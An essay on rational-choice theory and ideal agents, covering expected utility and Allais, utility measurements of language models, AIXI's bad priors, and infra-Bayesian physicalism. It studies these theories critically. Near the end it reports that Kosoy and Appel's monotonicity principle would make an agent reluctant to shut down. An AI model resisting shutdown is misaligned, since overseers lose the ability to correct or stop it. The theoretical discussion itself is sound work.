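Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived it from four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences. Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under continuity, if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if the other 90% is the same in both cases. (The same goes for any other percentage.)

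Anyone who meets these conditions acts as if they gave each outcome x a number u(x), called its utility, and chose the gamble with the highest average:

expected utility = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + ...

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the outcomes. The axioms don't mention numbers or averages, so this is a lot to get out of them.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published pairs of gambles on which many people make choices that violate the independence axiom. Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky gave a version of these gambles to 72 people in Israel for their paper *Prospect Theory* (1979). The prizes were imaginary and in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family earned about 3,000 a month. The table shows the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets. Participants chose between A and B, and between C and D.

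| Gamble | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 | 18% |
| B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 82% |
| C | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 83% |
| D | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 17% |

Most people chose B and C, and no utility function allows that combination. We are free to set the utility of winning nothing at zero. Preferring B to A then means

u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500) + 0.66 u(2,400), so 0.34 u(2,400) > 0.33 u(2,500)

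while preferring C to D means

0.33 u(2,500) > 0.34 u(2,400)

These contradict each other whatever the utilities are. Caution about money therefore doesn't explain the choices, because in this theory caution only changes the utilities.

The table also shows that people are breaking the independence axiom. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without that column, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. By independence, the column should make no difference, but the column makes B a sure thing, and most people care about that.

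The statistician Leonard Savage, who had built his own version of the theory, gave the answers it forbids when Allais asked him about similar gambles. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described how he then set out the gambles as a table of lottery tickets, saw that one column was irrelevant, and changed one of his choices. He believed this corrected a mistake. Savage saw the theory as an account of how people should choose, so he regarded choices that violate it as errors that don't refute it.

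This is a fair reply, but if we accept it, we need another way to check the theory, such as seeing whether people agree with Savage after thinking about it. In 1974 Tversky and Paul Slovic showed a small group of students Savage's argument alongside Allais's, and most of those who had broken the axiom went on breaking it.

One can also ask whether breaking the axiom does any harm. Suppose Dana owns gamble D and pays a small fee to swap it for C, which she prefers. Someone then draws the ticket and tells her only that its number is 34 or lower. D now pays 2,400 for certain, while C still carries a small risk of nothing, so Dana pays a second fee to swap back to D. If the number had been above 34, she would have paid one fee and won nothing. Either way, she would have done better to keep D. This is a good argument for independence, but Dana can avoid the loss by deciding beforehand to stick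 with C, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational person may do that.

The theorem still holds, but expected utility theory described people's choices so poorly that Kahneman and Tversky proposed a replacement. Its force as a norm depends on whether one finds the independence axiom compelling, and thoughtful people still disagree about that.

### Whether language models have utilities

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer another population to test. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 of them choices between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome x has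 an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and

chance of preferring x to y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The utilities predicted the answers better for larger models. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Answering by coin toss would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns for three outcomes are cycles. For the largest models the rate was below 1%. As models became more capable, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

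Small models did much worse on these tests, so passing them wasn't automatic. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive the models were as a sign of completeness, although the completeness axiom permits indifference. The models also could not decline to answer, so the test could hardly have revealed a missing preference. And because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, a model that always chose the option printed first would count as indifferent between everything, even though its choices were inconsistent.

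Even with a small average error on gambles, a model could also show Allais's pattern. If utility equals money, A is worth 2,409 and B is worth 2,400. A model that undervalued A by half a percent would choose B over A but still choose C over D. To test whether models obey independence, experimenters would have to offer them pairs like Allais's.

The coherence may come from the training text. People mostly agree that saving a life matters more than getting a parrot, so a model trained on their writing could rank outcomes consistently by copying their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and they suspect shared training data is the reason. If so, the result is better evidence about human writing than about what any capable agent must be like.

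Larger models also became less coherent in one respect. They discounted future money hyperbolically, as people tend to. Suppose money n months away is worth 1/(1 + n) of its value today. Then $100 today beats $150 next month, which is worth $75. But $150 in 13 months (worth $10.71) beats $100 in 12 months (worth $7.69). Someone who picks the $150 in that second choice will want to switch to the $100 once 12 months have passed. Each choice fits a utility function on the day it is made, but together they leave the model open to the kind of loss Dana suffered.

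The most widely repeated finding was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this from many forced choices, and they note that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. It isn't obvious which answer reflects the model's real preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to survey questions about cultural values changed a lot with how the questions were presented. That is a good reason to doubt particular exchange rates, but it doesn't explain why cycles become so rare in larger models.

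### AIXI and its bad priors

Expected utility theory takes a person's probabilities as given. AIXI also includes a rule for choosing them, which makes it more ambitious. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI in two parts, which we can write as

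ξ(e₁...eₜ | a₁...aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p that output e₁...eₜ when given a₁...aₜ

AIXI = the policy with the highest expected value of γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + ... under ξ

Each program p is a possible world that takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts. A program of length ℓ(p) has the same weight as in the Solomonoff prior, and ξ sums these weights to give the probability of a series of percepts. The numbers γ make distant rewards count for less. A policy specifies what to do after every history. AIXI learns because programs whose percepts don't match its history drop out of the sum. No computer can run AIXI, since no algorithm can work out what every program will do.

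AIXI is appealing because it combines a very general method of prediction with perfect planning, and needs no knowledge of any particular world. Hutter had also proved that it was optimal in several senses. It was Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable world and better in some. It also had the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that he and Shane Legg had proposed, the average reward over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more.

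Leike and Hutter proved that these results mean very little. Every policy is Pareto optimal in this setting, even one that does nothing forever, because some world rewards exactly the choices that policy makes and punishes all others, so no other policy can match it everywhere. The intelligence score depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. AIXI scores highest if the same language defines both the agent and the test, but if the agent's language is badly chosen, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

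Their main example is a language that makes one particular world very simple to describe. This world behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, but gives zero reward forever after any other action. Suppose the agent's prior gives this world a probability of 1/1.01, which leaves about 0.0099 for all other worlds combined. Acting would then be worth at most 0.0099, even if all those other worlds gave the maximum reward of 1. If doing nothing brings an average reward of 0.02, the agent will do nothing.

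The agent will also never learn that the trap isn't real. While the agent does nothing, the trap makes exactly the same predictions as the rest of the mixture, so no observation can change the odds between them. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly but follows a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

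A language that does this can be very similar to an ordinary one. With the numbers above, the bad language needs only about seven extra bits to express any program in the good one. In plain Solomonoff prediction, those bits would allow at most about seven extra mistakes. A predictor observes the outcome whatever it predicts, so the data eventually correct its bias, but even a small bias can last forever in an agent, which observes only the results of its own actions.

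*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from taking any action.

AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and Bayesian agents still do well eventually if they look far enough ahead and every world they consider lets them recover from mistakes. One repair is to make the agent explore more, but Leike and Hutter warn that the best-known version has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, probably very harmful or dangerous. Another is to allow only natural programming languages. Leike and Hutter think the languages in their proofs are clearly unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one in 2010 from how easily languages can simulate each other, and found that his method had no solution. The proofs show that the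 choice of language matters enormously, but for now theorists have to make it by taste.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI also stands outside the world it models. It sends actions to the world and receives percepts, but nothing in the world can change how it chooses. Real agents run on brains or computers, which other things in the world can damage, copy or predict. AIXI can't include a full description of itself among its hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI isn't. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that the same problem arises if the world contains another AIXI. Each agent's hypotheses then exclude the world it is in, so the guarantees about learning no longer apply.

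Researchers have tried to make the agent part of what it predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of planning them all. This is arguably closer to how people plan, since we often don't know what we will end up doing. But Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, cites a proof by Cole Wyeth and Hutter that training a predictor on whole histories, including the agent's actions, can lose the guarantees that hold when actions are kept separate.

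Suwandi's own theorems concern agents that only approximate the ideal. Suppose that a predictor's average training loss exceeds the ideal by η bits, that the true world takes K bits to describe, and that the agent reaches some situations κ times as often as they came up in training. The extra prediction error can then be of order

κ × η × 2^K

For a world of 20 bits, η = 0.001 and κ = 10, this is about 10,000. The total error over H steps can never exceed 2H, which is 2,000 for a run of a thousand steps, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a run of that length. Suwandi also proves that errors of this order do occur in some worlds. Planning makes the problem worse because a planner heads for situations where its model is too optimistic. An agent can therefore come very close to the ideal in training and still be far from it in use, which is a problem for anyone who treats AIXI as a limit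 that real systems approach.

### Whether language models predict like Solomonoff

AIXI's predictive half is easier to test than its planning half. Papers such as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argue that language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text, come close to Solomonoff's method. Researchers cannot sample exactly from Solomonoff's prior, but they can generate random programs, run them for a limited time and record the output. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained neural networks on such data.

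Wyeth asked the reverse question, whether models trained on ordinary text can predict such data. He had predicted to Showell that they could. In June 2025 he described the test in *LLM in-context learning as approximating Solomonoff*. He gave 10,000 strings of zeros and ones, printed by random programs, to GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. The models predicted the strings much better than statistical methods that look only at the last few symbols, even though those methods had trained on 10,000 similar strings. A network that Wyeth had trained for this task did best, by a small margin.

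The models could easily have failed, and Wyeth had said that failure would count heavily against the idea. But their success has more than one possible explanation. Larger models were not consistently better, although they should have been if training on text brings models steadily closer to Solomonoff's method. Mingard and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns in general, and that preference alone might be enough to beat such weak competitors. Wyeth leaves open whether the models approximate Solomonoff's method or do something else that happens to work.

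In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed strings of random characters through randomly chosen neural networks and trained a model on the results. The model had seen no real data, yet it predicted all six of his simple test datasets better than chance. On some it also beat a statistical method based on the last few characters, and larger models did better. Further training on real data, including ordinary language and computer code, was then faster and gave better results than training from scratch.

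This supports Solomonoff's basic assumption that data produced by computation share patterns that a learner can pick up in advance. But Bloem's random networks are only a rough substitute for programs weighted by length. The simple statistical method still performed better on some of the test data.

A later test went much less well for the theory. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran all 86 million valid programs up to 13 instructions long in a programming language with only five instructions, so they could calculate exactly what a Solomonoff-style reasoner should predict. They then either showed language models a few inputs and outputs of a hidden program and asked for the next output, or revealed an output one symbol at a time.

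The models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but their probabilities were poor. Of the 46 models whose probabilities were available, 45 gave probabilities further from the exact answer than a predictor that always gives equal chances to 0, 1 and the end of the string. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% of the questions correctly but scored 0.33 on a scale where the equal-chances predictor scores 0.5 and the exact reasoner scores 1. Larger models' probabilities were no closer to the exact answer.

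Much of the gap arose because the models mispredicted when strings would end. When Ozelim and Zenil looked only at the zeros and ones, 69 of 80 test runs still did worse than giving each equal chances. A bigger problem is that the models were not given the programming language or the prior. With programs this short, a different language could give quite different exact answers, so a model might reason well from different assumptions. The strings also ended within nine symbols, so the models had little chance to adjust.

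Another of their results depends less on the choice of prior. Whatever prior a Bayesian starts with, a new example that fits the true rule can never lower the probability they assign to that rule. They can still lose a right answer for a while if the example raises the probability of a wrong rule even more. The exact reasoner lost one right answer for every nine it gained, and always recovered it. The models lost one for every two they gained, and 24% of the tasks that a model had solved at some point ended with a wrong answer. Many of the mistakes were copies of an output the model had just seen. This looks more like careless pattern-matching than Bayesian reasoning from an unusual prior.

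### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy thinks AIXI's separation of agent and world is a basic mistake, and in 2021 Kosoy and Appel proposed a theory without it in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They argue that AIXI treats its own observations as central to the universe. "If every pixel of my camera goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short hypothesis for AIXI, because it can refer to its pixels directly. The same hypothesis stated in terms of atoms would be extremely long, because it would have to describe the camera. AIXI should therefore worry that throwing a towel over its camera will change the laws of physics.

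The theory has two main parts. In the first, infra-Bayesianism, an agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each action by its worst average result under any of them. If it thinks the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%, it plans a picnic as if the chance were 60%. This helps when the truth is too complicated to be among the agent's exact hypotheses. In the second part, physicalism, the agent has beliefs about the physical world and about the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform uses these beliefs to work out which computations the universe is running. If a calculator somewhere displays the answer to 7 × 9, the state of the world depends on that answer, so the universe is running the computation. The agent is just another computation, and its goals concern which computations run.

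Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that most of the case for the bridge transform rests on its "pleasing mathematical properties". One is that our uncertainty about computations should shrink, or at least not grow, as we learn more about the small-scale structure of the world. But a closer look might always reveal that some tiny feature depends on a computation we hadn't noticed. To keep this property, the bridge transform can be used to establish that a computation is running, but never to rule it out.

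This limits what the agent can want in an odd way. Suppose that it assigns a loss of 5 to an empty universe and a loss of 10 to a universe containing only a tortured mind. Most of us would want it to prevent the torture. But when the universe seems empty, the agent can't rule out that the tortured mind is running somewhere out of sight. Because it judges by the worst case, it assigns the apparently empty universe a loss of 10 too, and sees no point in preventing the torture. The same happens with anything else the agent would rather not have running, so it can only act on preferences under which running more computations is never worse. This restriction is called the monotonicity principle.

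It follows that, for an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. Kosoy and Appel note that such an agent would be reluctant to shut down. They also admit that people can imagine worlds worse than nothing, and that preferring nothing to such worlds seems coherent.

They listed four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible. The principle may be right for a perfect physicalist, which humans are not. The formalism may be wrong. An agent may always give some probability to an afterlife, so that death isn't quite the worst case. Or we should accept the strange conclusions. They thought it more plausible that the fault lay in human preferences than in their mathematics. Savage did much the same when he changed his choice to fit his axiom. But Savage had an argument that one column of tickets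 was irrelevant, whereas the monotonicity principle comes from a technical requirement with no obvious connection to values.

They also saw that they could easily avoid the principle by keeping only those possibilities in which as few computations run as the evidence allows. They rejected this repair because it would break the property about more detailed descriptions, and they expected that to interfere with learning. In 2025 *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* adopted a version of it. An agent can now believe that a computation isn't running, so it can care about preventing one from running.

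The repair breaks a closely related property, that better information should never add possibilities. Suppose a computation gives either 1 or 2, and an agent has no idea which, or how the answer relates to the physical world. Under the new rule, it concludes that the world doesn't depend on the answer, so the computation isn't running. If it then learns that the answer is 1, it concludes that the computation is running, which it had previously ruled out. The original theory would have kept both possibilities open. Theorists have given up some mathematical tidiness to allow more sensible values, and this seems a good trade, but nobody has shown that agents of either kind can learn. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls the missing theory of learning the biggest remaining gap.

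The case for the revised theory still relies partly on elegance. The post proves that a mixture of two acceptable hypotheses is itself acceptable, and counts such results as weak evidence that the concept is natural. A stronger argument is that the theory, though meant to solve the problem of the privileged observer, also gives answers about copies of agents, rewards that no one observes, and what it means for two agents to share a goal. Physicists admire general relativity for similar reasons, but astronomers could test it by measuring the bending of starlight, whereas the revised theory's answers are judged mostly by people who like the theory.

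### Which checks can correct a theorist's taste

A check can correct theorists only if it can go against their hopes and they accept the result. Theorems have met both conditions best. Hutter had proved that AIXI was optimal in several ways, and then helped to prove that those results were nearly empty. The later proof was about AIXI itself, so he could hardly dismiss it as applying only to imperfect agents. But a theorem can only show whether a theory has some property, and someone has to decide which properties matter. Leike and Hutter ended by asking what a good standard for intelligent agents would be, which their theorems couldn't answer.

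The people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments had no stake in the axioms of expected utility theory, so their choices were independent of theorists' taste. The results changed how economists describe behaviour. They had much less effect on the theory as a standard for how people should choose, because its defenders can always reply that people make mistakes.

Judgements about particular cases are the check most affected by the theorists' bias, because the same few people usually invent the theory and judge the cases. These people also get little of the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought reliable intuition requires. Savage gave up his intuition to keep his axiom, while the mathematics of infra-Bayesian physicalism was eventually changed to fit intuition, and there is no general rule for deciding which to revise. It would help to ask people who have never heard of the theory,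 and to show them the arguments on both sides, as Slovic and Tversky did.

The behaviour of AI systems is only a partly independent check on these theories. Engineers build language models to be useful, not to satisfy axioms, but the models learn from human writing, including writing about rational choice. Researchers also tend to design the tests in the theory's own terms, for instance by looking for a utility function and reporting how well it fits. Systems that learn by trial and error are no better for testing expected utility, because engineers usually train them to maximise average reward, which builds the theory in from the start.

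Ozelim and Zenil's results show that experiments on AI can count against a theory. But anyone who regards Solomonoff's method as an ideal can say that today's models fall short of it, just as Savage could say that Allais's subjects fell short of his. Supporters of naturalness defended their principle in a similar way when they raised the amount of tuning they would accept. Wyeth made his prediction about GPT-2 beforehand, so a failure would have been harder to explain away, but many other accounts of language models would also have passed his test.
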